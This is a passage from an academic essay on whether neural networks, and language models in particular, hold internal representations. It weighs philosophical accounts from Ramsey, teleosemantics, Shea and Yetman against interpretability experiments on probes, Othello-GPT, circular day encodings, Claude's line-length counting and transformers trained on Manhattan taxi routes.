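Williams holds that the arrangement of states can itself carry content, as long as the model exploits it. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state with the right causes and history could be about uranium wherever it lay in the space. But they accept that an arrangement can contribute to what its states are about once some of them are connected to the world. In the example of the five temperatures, a causal link between the state at 0 and freezing weather would rule out the reversed pairing. If distance in the space stands for difference in temperature, the positions would then settle what the other four states are about.

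The resulting contents may not be what people expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's unusual training could lead it to track features of the world that don't match human concepts. The region that researchers label "dog", for example, might have the function of tracking something English has no word for.

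## What makes an internal state a representation in a robust sense?

We need a reason to think that a network's state is about anything before we ask whether it is about dogs or about something English has no word for. The philosopher William Ramsey, who argued together with Stich and Garon in 1990 that some networks would leave no room for beliefs, later wrote a book on this problem. In what he calls the job description challenge, he asks anyone who calls a state a representation to explain what it does as a representation, beyond causing other things to happen.

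In the book's opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey (2007) imagines someone who proposes a representational theory of disease but uses "representation" only for viruses and bacteria. These would explain a great deal, but not by representing anything. Ramsey thinks that much of cognitive science is in a similar position, and compares it to astronomy after Copernicus. In Ptolemy's system, the stars kept their formation as they circled the Earth because they were fixed to a solid sphere. Copernicus proposed that the Earth turns instead, so the sphere was no longer needed, but astronomers kept it for decades. Ramsey thinks that theories that describe the mind as processing symbols did need representations, while researchers on brains and neural networks have mostly kept only the word.

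He offers no strict definition, because he thinks the ordinary concept of representation is too varied for one. He asks instead whether a state works in a way we would recognise as representing, and concedes that this takes judgement. For example, driftwood that washes up by chance in the shape of a route to a nearby lake represents nothing until someone uses it as a map.

### Receptors and models

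A receptor is a state that some feature of the world regularly and reliably causes. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* gives as examples cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, cells in a frog's brain that respond to flies, and the mechanism a Venus flytrap uses to detect prey. Ramsey thinks we can explain everything receptors do by treating them as relays. He warns that if receptors were representations, immune responses would represent diseases.

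Fred Dretske proposed that a receptor becomes a representation when a system uses it to produce behaviour because of what it indicates. Ramsey rejects this too. A locksmith puts pins in a lock because they match the key, but a purely mechanical description still explains everything the lock does.

Ramsey does accept structural representations, in which a system contains a model of some domain and uses it to draw conclusions about that domain. For example, someone planning a drive might trace the route on a map, and we can't explain why this helps without mentioning that the lines on the map stand for streets.

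Morgan (2013), however, argues in *Representations gone mental* that the notions of receptor and model are not really distinct. A thermometer is a receptor, but the order of its column's possible heights mirrors the order of the temperatures. One reply is that only the whole range of possible readings mirrors anything, and a thermometer never has more than one reading at a time.

Akagi defends receptors differently, proposing that scientists call them representations only in systems they regard as organisms. This would explain why nobody says a lock has representations. But whether a network's states count as representations would then depend on whether researchers regard the network as something like an organism.

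### Knowledge that exists only as a disposition

Ramsey is equally doubtful about tacit representation. We might say, for example, that the four shared weights of the town memory tacitly represent where Elm and Oak are, because they dispose the memory to output the right position for each key. Ramsey (2007) argues against this usage in *Tacit representation and its problems*. According to Grush's (2008) review of the book, also titled *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey's reasoning is that almost everything has dispositions, and that we lose no explanatory power by talking about dispositions instead.

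But a list of dispositions leaves out how a system produces them. One network might store separate answers to "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is the French parliament in?", while another uses a single internal state to answer both. The two networks would give the same answers, but damaging that shared state would make the second network get both questions wrong. Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge requires a shared cause of this kind. Budding, in *What do language models know when they know language?*, adapts it to language models, where researchers can look for shared causes by intervening on internal states. Tacit knowledge in this sense is more than a disposition, although Ramsey could still ask why the shared cause counts as a representation.

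Grush also objects to Ramsey's larger conclusion. Ramsey discusses models mainly in connection with symbolic computing, and receptors and tacit knowledge in connection with networks, which makes it seem that networks can't contain models. But on some theories of motor control, the brain uses an internal model to predict the effects of a movement, and that model is nothing like a classical symbol system. It would be a structural representation by Ramsey's own standard.

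### History, success and damage

According to teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and others developed, a state represents something because of a function that it, or the mechanism that produces it, acquired through a history of selection. Hearts, for example, pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because that is why natural selection preserved them. A failing heart still has that function, and a state can similarly misrepresent what it represents.

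The best-known difficulty for teleosemantics is Swampman, whom Donald Davidson imagined in 1987. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks to his house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. Its states have no history of selection, so teleosemantics implies that none of them represents anything. Defenders usually accept this, but reply that they are explaining what representation is in the actual world. They argue that an imagined duplicate doesn't refute their theory, just as an imaginary liquid that looks like water doesn't refute the claim that water is H₂O.

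Similarly, suppose someone fills a network with random weights that happen to match those of a trained language model exactly. Both networks give the same outputs and respond in the same way to every intervention, but only the trained network's states have a history of selection. If teleosemantics is right, researchers cannot settle whether a network's states represent anything by experimenting on its insides alone, because they also need to know where its weights came from.

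In a 2018 book, Nicholas Shea keeps a role for this history but gives more weight to how the system works now. The system must reliably bring about some outcome, and evolution, learning or the system's own survival must have helped to stabilise it. The system's states are representations when their relations to the world, such as correlations or structural correspondences, help to explain how it achieves that outcome. For example, a squirrel gets to a bird feeder under many conditions. An account of its nerves and muscles would differ each time, but one explanation covers every case if the squirrel represents where things are and has the feeder as its goal. On Shea's view, Swampman has no representations at first but soon acquires them, as its behaviour keeps it alive and it learns from the results.

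Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski suggest a test for inner maps. If success depends on how well the map matches the territory, making the match worse should make success less likely. In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin describes spoiling a map of Europe by letting one dot stand for both Paris and Rome, or by putting Rome north of Paris.

Gładziejewski's full account requires that a map match its target and that this match guide action. The map must also be able to guide action when its target isn't affecting it, as when someone in Buenos Aires plans a trip to Tokyo. And the system using the map must be able to detect the map's errors, for instance by noticing that it keeps getting lost.

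### Four conditions and three levels

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes conditions that apply to artificial systems as well as animals. A system's internal state represents a feature if it meets all four:

- **Information:** the state carries information about the feature.
- **Exploitability:** the system can use that information.
- **Behaviour:** using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances would not disrupt.
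- **Role:** the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

The measure of information is the mutual information of two variables:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. If a driver is equally likely to be in any of four districts, the uncertainty is 2 bits. An internal state that distinguishes the two northern districts from the two southern ones leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit of information about the district. Any amount above zero meets this condition, so the other three conditions have to rule out most of the states that aren't representations.

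Jacqueline Harding proposed similar criteria in 2023. According to Yetman, they require that a pattern of activations carry information about a property, that the system use this information to perform a particular task, and that the pattern be able to misrepresent the property. Yetman objects to tying representation to one task, because having a map of Toronto should help explain trips between any two points in the city.

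Yetman also drops the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent, arguing that accuracy alone doesn't explain success. Someone who always holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver who uses only the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything else.

The upside-down map is a convincing example because its labels make it a map of Toronto whichever way its owner holds it. An inner map has no labels. If an animal always went the opposite way from the one its inner map showed, it would get lost when the map matched the terrain and find its way when the map was upside down. It would then be exploiting the upside-down correspondence. The link between accuracy and success is therefore harder to give up for inner maps than for paper ones.

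Yetman adds that knowledge represents things but can't be false. But an accurate map can't be inaccurate either, and maps in general can be wrong. Ramsey sides with Harding and thinks we would doubt that a supposed representation was representing at all if it could never misrepresent.

Baker and colleagues sort the ways researchers use "representation" into three levels rather than choosing one definition. At Level 1, the word is used loosely for any state that carries information. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. For example, the retina's activity contains enough information to identify an object, but extracting it takes a complicated calculation. A simple linear decoder can read the object's identity from later visual areas. The processing in between can't add information about the object, but it can make the information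 more usable.

Level 3 requires that the system use the state. Laakso and Cottrell's distance comparisons belong to Level 2, because they can show that two networks hold similar information in similar formats without showing that either network uses it. To test for use, researchers can feed one network's activations into the later layers of another and measure how well the combination performs. Baker and colleagues don't consider Level 3 better than the others, only suited to different questions. Evidence that a system uses a state may not settle what the state represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain controls its snapping at prey, but they still disagree about what the activity there represents.

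### A street map and some spilled milk

Yetman contrasts using a map of Toronto to navigate with being able to use it only to soak up spilled milk. The map carries the same information either way, but whether it counts as a representation depends on the account:

| Account | Used to steer | Used to soak up milk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ramsey | It does the job of a map | It does the job of a paper towel |
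| Teleosemantics | It represents the streets | It still represents the streets, because someone made it to guide people |
| Shea | The match with the streets explains why the driver arrives | Absorbency explains why the floor is clean |
| Gładziejewski and Miłkowski | Redrawing the streets wrongly gets the driver lost | Redrawing the streets makes no difference |
| Yetman | It meets all four conditions | It meets only the information condition |
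| Harding | It represents the streets for the task of navigating | It represents nothing for the task of mopping |
| Baker and colleagues, Level 1 | Representation | Representation |
| Baker and colleagues, Level 2 | Representation | Representation, if someone could still read it |
| Baker and colleagues, Level 3 | Representation | Not a representation |

The example also shows how to apply the damage test. Tearing the map in half would make it worse at both jobs, so a drop in performance doesn't by itself show that anyone uses the map's match with Toronto. Redrawing the streets is a better test because it changes the match but leaves the paper just as absorbent. If the driver relies on the match, they should get lost in the particular way we would expect from the new drawing.

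Yetman presents the conditions as sufficient for representation and stays neutral on whether they are necessary, so a state that fails them could still be a representation. But Yetman also concludes that the map doesn't represent which ink the printing factory had, because the map plays no part in any behaviour related to ink. That conclusion follows only if the role condition is necessary.

### Control without representation

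Tim van Gelder, who defined distribution as superposition, later used a steam engine to argue that intelligent behaviour may not need representations. A device could keep the engine at a steady speed by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target, calculating a correction and adjusting the steam valve. James Watt's governor keeps the speed steady without these steps. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the valve a little.

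At a steady speed, the angle θ between each arm and the spindle satisfies:

cos θ = g / (lω²)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arm and ω is the spindle's speed of rotation. With half-metre arms, the angle is about 44° at 50 turns a minute and about 60° at 60 turns a minute. So the angle carries information about the speed, and the valve responds to it. Van Gelder nevertheless denied that the angle represents the speed. When the speed changes, the arms lag behind or overshoot, so the angle no longer corresponds neatly to the speed. The angle and the speed also continuously affect each other, and equations that link the two explain the governor without using the concept of representation.

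William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, because it stands in for the speed in controlling the valve, which is the arms' function. The governor also seems to meet all four of Yetman's conditions, since it keeps the speed steady under varying loads using a state that carries information about the speed. Anyone who finds this verdict absurd needs a stricter account, such as Gładziejewski's, which would exclude the governor because its arms can't guide anything while they are disconnected from the engine.

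The governor is also a poor model for many kinds of thinking, because it responds only to the engine's current speed. Planning and imagination concern things that are absent or don't exist. Baker and colleagues note that such abilities are hard to explain without internal states whose function depends on what they represent.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that people represent things when they use language, but deny that basic cognition has any content. A tree's rings vary with its age, but they are neither true nor false. Hutto and Myin argue that giving a state a biological function doesn't give it content either. Selection can explain why a frog snaps at flies without any state in the frog having a truth condition. In their view, content of that kind arose only with shared practices such as public language.

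Hutto and Myin's opponents can reply that a state can be inaccurate without resembling a statement. If a rat's inner map puts the food in the wrong arm of a maze, the mismatch explains which wrong turn the rat takes. Hutto and Myin could answer that the mismatch is real but that we add the idea that it is an error. The dispute is therefore about whether a standard for success also provides a standard for accuracy. Their view does not easily settle the case of language models, because these models process public language but may not take part in the practices that give it content.

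### Are there maps to observe?

Facchin adopts Gładziejewski's conditions and argues that nothing researchers have observed in the brain meets them. An earlier draft of the paper, which gives the arguments in detail, discusses areas of the brain where neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the body. Facchin argues that this layout doesn't guide action, because a neuron's effects depend on its connections and not on its location. In one experiment, researchers connected infrared sensors to such an area in rats. Rats whose connections ignored the area's layout learned their task more slowly than the others, but eventually did as well.

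The argument is weaker for place cells, because cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, and this tendency does affect processing. Facchin objects that these cells also respond to smells and the timing of events, so they don't match places one to one. But patterns across many cells might match places one to one even if single cells don't.

Facchin has a separate objection to treating activation patterns as a map. A paper map has all its dots at once, but a group of neurons has only one activation pattern at a time. The patterns for different places therefore can't be parts of a single map, and the state space that contains them is a scientist's summary of what the neurons could do. Shea avoids this problem by defining a structural representation as a collection of states. Facchin replies that such a collection is an abstraction and so can't be a working part of a mechanism.

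This is a serious objection to calling the state space of Churchland's face network a map. It doesn't apply to a table of embeddings, because the rows for France, Spain and Paris are all in the weights at once. A language model also has activations for many tokens at the same time. Even for patterns that occur one at a time, Facchin allows that a match between the whole range of patterns and a domain might help determine what each pattern represents.

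Facchin also rules out superposed weights as representations, because each weight contributes to many contents and so can't match any one of them. One possible reply is that the town memory's natural parts are the contributions that the two keys retrieve, rather than its individual weights. Those contributions match the towns one to one.

By contrast, Piccinini and Thompson (2018) argue in *Neural Representations Observed* that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, so representations are as real as neurons. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated cells in a mouse's visual cortex and the mouse behaved as if it saw something that wasn't there. He counts this as a state performing its function without its usual cause. But a doorbell also rings if someone short-circuits its wires,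 and Ramsey could call both the doorbell's circuit and the mouse's cells relays. The evidence would be stronger if the mouse activated such states itself to plan or remember.

Poldrack also argues that any system that behaves intelligently must contain representations. A greyscale photo of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so the number of possible images of that size has about 3.7 million digits. No system could store a separate response to every image, so it needs internal structure that reflects the structure of the world. This is a strong argument against pure memorisation, but it doesn't show that the internal structure is a representation. The shape of a bird's wing also reflects how air behaves, and few people would say that the wing represents air.

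Poldrack explains what misrepresentation could mean for a geometric state. A tiny change to a photo of a panda can make a network classify it as a gibbon, because the network's activation lands in the region of the space that training associated with gibbons. He calls this an error because we know the network's training objective.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan accepts that there are representations but treats their everyday content as an explanatory gloss. On her account, a theory of a computational mechanism specifies which mathematical function the mechanism computes and how. For example, part of a visual system might find where the brightness of an image changes most sharply. In our surroundings these changes usually mark the edges of objects, so we say the mechanism represents edges. In a world where shadows caused nearly all such changes, the mechanism would compute the same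 function, but we would describe its content differently.

In the toy arrangement of countries and capitals, the mathematical description is that the network adds (0, 3) to a vector, and the gloss is that it gets from France to Paris. The gloss is useful for explanation. We can calculate which vector the network produces from the mathematics alone, but to explain why its answer is correct, we have to mention the countries, their capitals and how the vectors match them.

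Egan can accept that this match is real and still hold that the content we assign depends on what we want to explain. Richmond, one of Baker's co-authors, instead defends a realist account of representational explanation. Researchers could run the same experiments under either position, since both require knowing which function the system computes and how that function helps it in its surroundings.

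### What a learned geometry would have to do

Suppose a language model's embeddings put each capital at roughly the same offset from its country. This arrangement carries information that a simple decoder can read, so it is a representation at Levels 1 and 2 whether or not the model uses it. At Level 3 and under Yetman's conditions, the model must also use it to produce answers. Shea would require that the arrangement's match with real countries and capitals help explain why the answers are right, and that training have stabilised this success. Defenders of teleosemantics consider the training history essential.

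Gładziejewski's account is easier to satisfy in one respect, because Paris isn't acting on the model while it answers a question about France. But the model must also be able to detect errors in the arrangement, and it is unclear how it could do this within a single forward pass. Hutto and Myin would ask whether the model takes part in the practices that give language its content. Egan would still consider "about Paris" a gloss, however well the model used the arrangement.

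Levin's idea of navigation also raises the question of what directs the movement. Ward (2026) argues that a state directing action is a representation only if it can help bring about the same outcome through different kinds of behaviour. A driver's goal meets this condition because she can take another road when one is closed, but an offset that a network always adds in the same way would not meet it.

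Most of these philosophers would still agree that an arrangement the network never uses doesn't represent anything, even if a probe can read it accurately. For the arrangement to be a structural representation, the network must use the relations between the vectors, not only the individual vectors. If a network used the vector for France purely as a label, that vector's distance from the one for Spain would make no difference to the network's answer, so the network wouldn't be using the geometry as a map.

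## Do language models use their internal geometry as a representation?

Probes give the weakest evidence that a language model uses an arrangement of its activations. Interventions give stronger evidence if changing the activations changes the model's behaviour in the way we would expect from the arrangement. The strongest evidence shows that distances, angles or other relations among the activations affect what the model does.

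### Reading places and dates

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe an influential early result by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who fitted linear probes to the activations of Llama-2 language models as they processed the names of places and events. The models had learned only from text. The probes predicted roughly where a place was and when an event had happened, even for names they hadn't been fitted on. The same probes worked for cities and landmarks, and changing the prompt made little difference.

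If a linear probe can read information from a model's activations, the information is there in a simple format, but the model may not use it. Suppose a network's activations recorded only the moves played so far in a board game. A powerful probe could learn the rules during its own training and work out the position on the board, even though the network never did. Researchers therefore prefer small linear probes, but these can mislead too. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a network trained on taxi routes and predicted the latitude and longitude of street intersections from its activations. The predictions explained 98.8% of the variation, but predictions from an untrained network of the same design still explained about 53%, because random weights scramble the input but preserve some of its information.

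A probe can also find the wrong property. Yetman describes probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained to distinguish true statements from false ones. The probes did well on the original kinds of statement, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, sometimes to below chance. They had presumably found something that only correlated with truth in the training examples. Even a feature that does track the right property may have little effect. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments on formal languages in which internal features matched properties of the input but had limited influence on the computation.

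### Changing the board

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on millions of lists of moves such as "F5, D6, C3", without describing the rules or the board. At its best, the model predicted legal moves 99.99% of the time. Probes could classify each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

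Li's group then edited the activations to encode a different board. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board, even for boards that no real game could produce. If the model had not been using the information the probes found, editing it should not have changed the predictions in this way.

Li needed nonlinear probes, but Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear ones worked if they tested whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. The earlier linear probes had failed because they tested for the wrong property. Nanda's group could flip a piece by adding a vector to the activations, and the predicted moves again changed to match.

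Interventions need controls, because randomly damaging a network also changes its behaviour. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires an edit to change the targeted information without corrupting the rest, and compares it with random edits and edits towards the wrong target. The changes in Othello-GPT's predictions were specific enough that general damage is an unlikely explanation.

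But the model doesn't always rely on its internal board. Nanda's group found that late in a game, the model often computes its next move before it has computed the board, probably because almost every empty square is legal by then. Other researchers have suggested that it uses thousands of narrow rules to get from the board to its moves.

The experiments also provide little evidence about geometry. They treat the board as a set of directions in activation space that record the state of each square, and the results don't require neighbouring squares to have similar directions. Othello-GPT clearly uses a record of the board, but that record could be more like a list of 64 entries than a map.

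### Can lookup explain this?

Yetman argues, against some critics, that language models must do more than store patterns from their training text and return them when asked, because a lookup table returns only what someone has put into it. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

Li's group retrained Othello-GPT without any games that begin with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed about a quarter of all possible games. When they tested it on ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were still legal.

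Yetman's other example is an experiment by Patel and Pavlick on a pretrained language model. They gave it 60 examples of colour names paired with numerical colour codes, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they paired codes and names at random. They then rotated the whole colour space, which gave every name a new code but kept the distances between colours the same. The model scored 36%, although its training text is unlikely to have contained the rotated pairs.

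A defender of lookup could say that the tables are approximate. A translation program that compares words by their letters could match "kitty" to "kitten" and answer *chaton*, even if its table didn't include "kitty". Yetman replies that the groups of similar inputs in such a table are themselves representations. But this is a much weaker sense of "representation", since the program represents patterns of letters and nothing about cats. Yetman's argument is convincing against exact lookup tables. It doesn't show that a model represents anything beyond its input, a question Yetman deliberately leaves open.

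Sometimes a network first memorises answers and later learns to compute them geometrically. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. At first it got every training sum right but did badly on others, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it could also do new sums. By then it was placing the numbers on a circle and adding their angles. On a clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, which add up to 420°, or one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The network later discarded what it had memorised. This network uses the relations among the positions to compute its answers, although its task is much simpler than most of what people ask a chatbot to do.

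### Steering around a circle

Large language models also arrange days and months in circles. Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, has tested whether these shapes can be used to control a model. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth loop through the seven averages.

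They then replaced the model's activation with points on a path from one day to another. Along the loop from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, the probability jumped between days that weren't adjacent, and near the midpoint in some tasks, unrelated words became more probable than any single answer of the right kind. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a similar result in a network that predicts images of a car in a valley. Moving the activation along a fitted curve moved the car smoothly over the hills, while moving it along a straight line garbled the picture or made the car jump.

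These results are useful for controlling a model, but they are weaker evidence that the model itself uses the loop. Suppose the seven days had arbitrary codes, all at right angles to one another. A curve drawn through the codes for Monday through Thursday would also produce those days in order, because it passes through each day's activation.

Wurgaft and colleagues also found that distances along the loop match distances along a similar curve through the model's output probabilities, with a correlation of 0.99. Arbitrary codes joined in calendar order would also do well on this test, since both distances mostly count the steps from one day to another. Straight-line distances between activations are more informative because they don't depend on how anyone draws the curve. Their correlation with the output distances was 0.89 for days, so neighbouring days do lie close together, but only 0.36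 for ages.

The choice of layer also matters, because layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, where the activations may encode an answer the model has already worked out. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) edited activations during calculations with months, days and clock times. Edits aimed at the input had more effect in earlier layers, while those aimed at the output had more effect in later ones. Edits aimed at the input had almost no effect when they changed only the angle of an activation. A circle in a late layer is therefore poor evidence that the model finds its answer by moving around that circle.

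### Counting characters

The best evidence that a large language model uses curved geometry comes from predicting line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model has to determine whether the next word fits on the line, but its input doesn't state how long each token is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains much of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

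The model's average activations for 1 to 150 characters since the last line break form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe can predict the count, explaining 98.5% of its variation, even though the counts don't lie on a straight line. The researchers explain the curve as a compromise. On a straight line, 150 counts would either be too close together to tell apart or require very long vectors, while giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

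The model also places the line width on a curve. Certain attention heads, the components that compare tokens and move information between them, multiply both curves by their weights and take dot products between the results. Before the multiplication, the cosine between a count and a width never exceeds about 0.25. Afterwards it is close to 1 when the width is slightly greater than the count, so the head responds when the line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left.

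The relations among the vectors matter at this step because the two curves have similar shapes, which lets a single set of weights line up all the counts with the right widths. If the codes were arbitrary and at right angles to each other, the weights would need a separate link for each count, and six dimensions cannot hold 150 such codes.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by removing the dimensions that hold the count. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, and barely changed elsewhere. In another test, the model had written 42 characters of a 50-character line, and the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. The researchers replaced the average activation for 42 with the averages for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. Making the replacement only in the six dimensions was enough to produce this effect.

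The researchers also used the mechanism to predict a mistake the model would make. Some of the attention heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the text without changing the length of the line interfered with these heads and disrupted the model's line breaking. Of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that caused serious disruption mostly came from code or were used as separators.

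This meets most of the requirements for a structural representation. The curve matches a real quantity, the model's processing depends on the curve's shape, and a wrong position on it leads to a particular kind of error. Line length is also a property of text, so it doesn't matter here whether a model trained on text can refer to anything outside text.

The shape of the curve doesn't fully determine how well a model does, though. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a model given extra training directly on the task with one given extra training to match an idealised spiral. The second model matched the spiral better over the full range of counts (an R² of 0.34, compared with 0.19), but its line breaks were off by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 for the first.

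Gurnee and colleagues couldn't fully explain this small skill. For example, they don't know how the model estimates the width from several earlier lines or how it handles words made of several tokens. They first tried using probes and edits alone, which went badly because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They made progress only after an automated method broke the activations down into simpler features, some of which turned out to track counts. Even then, working out the geometry took them a lot of time, and they expect it to be harder for concepts that are less easy to measure than a character count.

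### A map of Manhattan

A model can also seem to have a map when its behaviour suggests it doesn't. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with random variations in street lengths, and others from random walks.

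Nearly every turn the models chose was legal, but legality is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the discs, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because the columns are rarely full.

They therefore used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. Beckmann and colleagues later measured how many intersections they could reliably identify from each model's activations, as shown in the last row of the table.

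| Measure | Shortest routes | Varied shortest routes | Random walks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal next turns | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Current intersection identified by a probe | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Consistency after equivalent routes (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns | 6% | 4% | 100% |
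| Valid routes with detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the street map from routes that the random-walk model produced. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes alone don't explain the model's errors.

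In Othello, a model trained on championship games failed the consistency test, while one trained on randomly generated games did well and kept playing legally after forced moves. Evidence that one Othello model tracks the board coherently therefore doesn't show that another does.

### A good map and a poor sense of location

Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk model's internals and concluded that its map is accurate. In one test, the model's route had reached an intersection one move from the destination. They edited the model's activations to place it at a different intersection, also one move away but in another direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then output the move that was right for the new location. It never did so without the edit, and edits towards random intersections worked only 8% of the time.

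They also found evidence of streets. When they added the vector for an intersection and gave the model a move, the vector for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of the streets they tested.

On their account, the model sometimes fails to track its position on this map. The vectors for about 4,500 intersections lie mostly in 244 dimensions, so activating one partly activates others. Long or unusual routes weaken the signal for the current intersection, and the model may then output a turn that is legal at another intersection but not at the current one. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the success rate on routes with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and consistency after equivalent routes rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, but many failures remain, so either their correction was incomplete or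 there is another problem too.

In the model's map of Manhattan, intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors, and their distance apart in the city matters less. A probe can read their coordinates very accurately, but Beckmann and colleagues say they haven't shown that the model uses this information. They have shown that a move takes the model from the vector for one intersection to the vector for the next, as a street connects the two intersections. The model uses this structural correspondence, which depends on the links between states rather than the distances between them.

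The model uses geometry to choose a direction. Its activations include a circular pattern for the bearing from the current intersection to the destination. Fixing this pattern at a particular bearing made the taxi head that way. With the pattern removed, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. Finding the bearing presumably requires some information about where both places are.

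### Getting there without a map

Vafa's original conclusion still looks right for the models trained on shortest routes. Their activations reliably identify few intersections, and a few detours are enough to make them fail. Yet the model trained on exact shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new start-destination pairs.

Success of this kind doesn't require a map. Yetman imagines Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. She could use a map in her head, or she could rely on a habit of always turning right, if the street layout happened to suit it. Her arrival alone wouldn't show which she had used.

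Models trained on the taxi data may have learned a more elaborate habit, piecing together familiar stretches of routes to the same destination. This could work well on new journeys because any part of a shortest route is itself a shortest route. The training data contained 2.9 million shortest routes, or about 630 for each intersection if the destinations were evenly spread. These models also have a compass like the random-walk model's, which would help them choose between turns. But a detour would take them to places that few training routes to that destination passed through.

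Navigating well therefore has to include recovering from a closed road and recognising the same corner from a different side, as a driver who knows the city can, as well as reaching the destination. By this standard, the random-walk model navigates Manhattan much better than the other two, even though the shortest-route model gives more direct routes.

### Do these results add up to representation?

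Goldstein and Levinstein survey the main philosophical theories of representation and conclude that language models have robust internal representations. They consider five conditions. A model's internal states must carry information, cause behaviour, take part in reasoning that resembles everyday reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. They count training as selection because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors. They are less sure whether language models' dispositions to act are stable enough for the models to count as having beliefs and desires.

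Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world could help a language model predict the next word, since someone who understands physics will find it easier to predict the words in a physics textbook. This is their answer to the common objection that these models learn only to predict the next word. Their argument explains why training might produce representations, but experiments are needed to show that it did. The shortest-route model, for example, predicts turns extremely well but shows little sign of a coherent map.

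Goldstein and Levinstein's survey also takes its evidence from different models. The evidence about places comes from probes on Llama-2, the causal evidence comes largely from Othello-GPT, and much of the evidence about structure comes from GPT-3's answers to questions about colours and directions. Evidence that one model meets one condition doesn't show that another model's internal states meet the rest. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to a degree, and argue that language models meet them to a higher degree. For that comparison to support their conclusion, the same internal states should meet several conditions to a high degree.

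Claude's internal count of the characters in a line is a good candidate for a geometry used as a representation. It carries information, drives the model's line breaks, has a shape that the model's processing depends on, and developed through training that rewarded correct predictions. The count doesn't seem to be part of anything like everyday reasoning, but neither does much of what the brain represents when a person judges whether a word will fit at the end of a line.

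## Does positional structure amount to knowledge?

Claude's activations can represent the number of characters on a line without Claude knowing that number. A gazetteer represents where Paris is but knows nothing. On the traditional view, knowing a fact requires a belief that is true, and not by luck. But knowing how to swim may not involve believing any facts. This second kind of knowledge seems to fit a network that navigates a space.

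### Knowing how and knowing that

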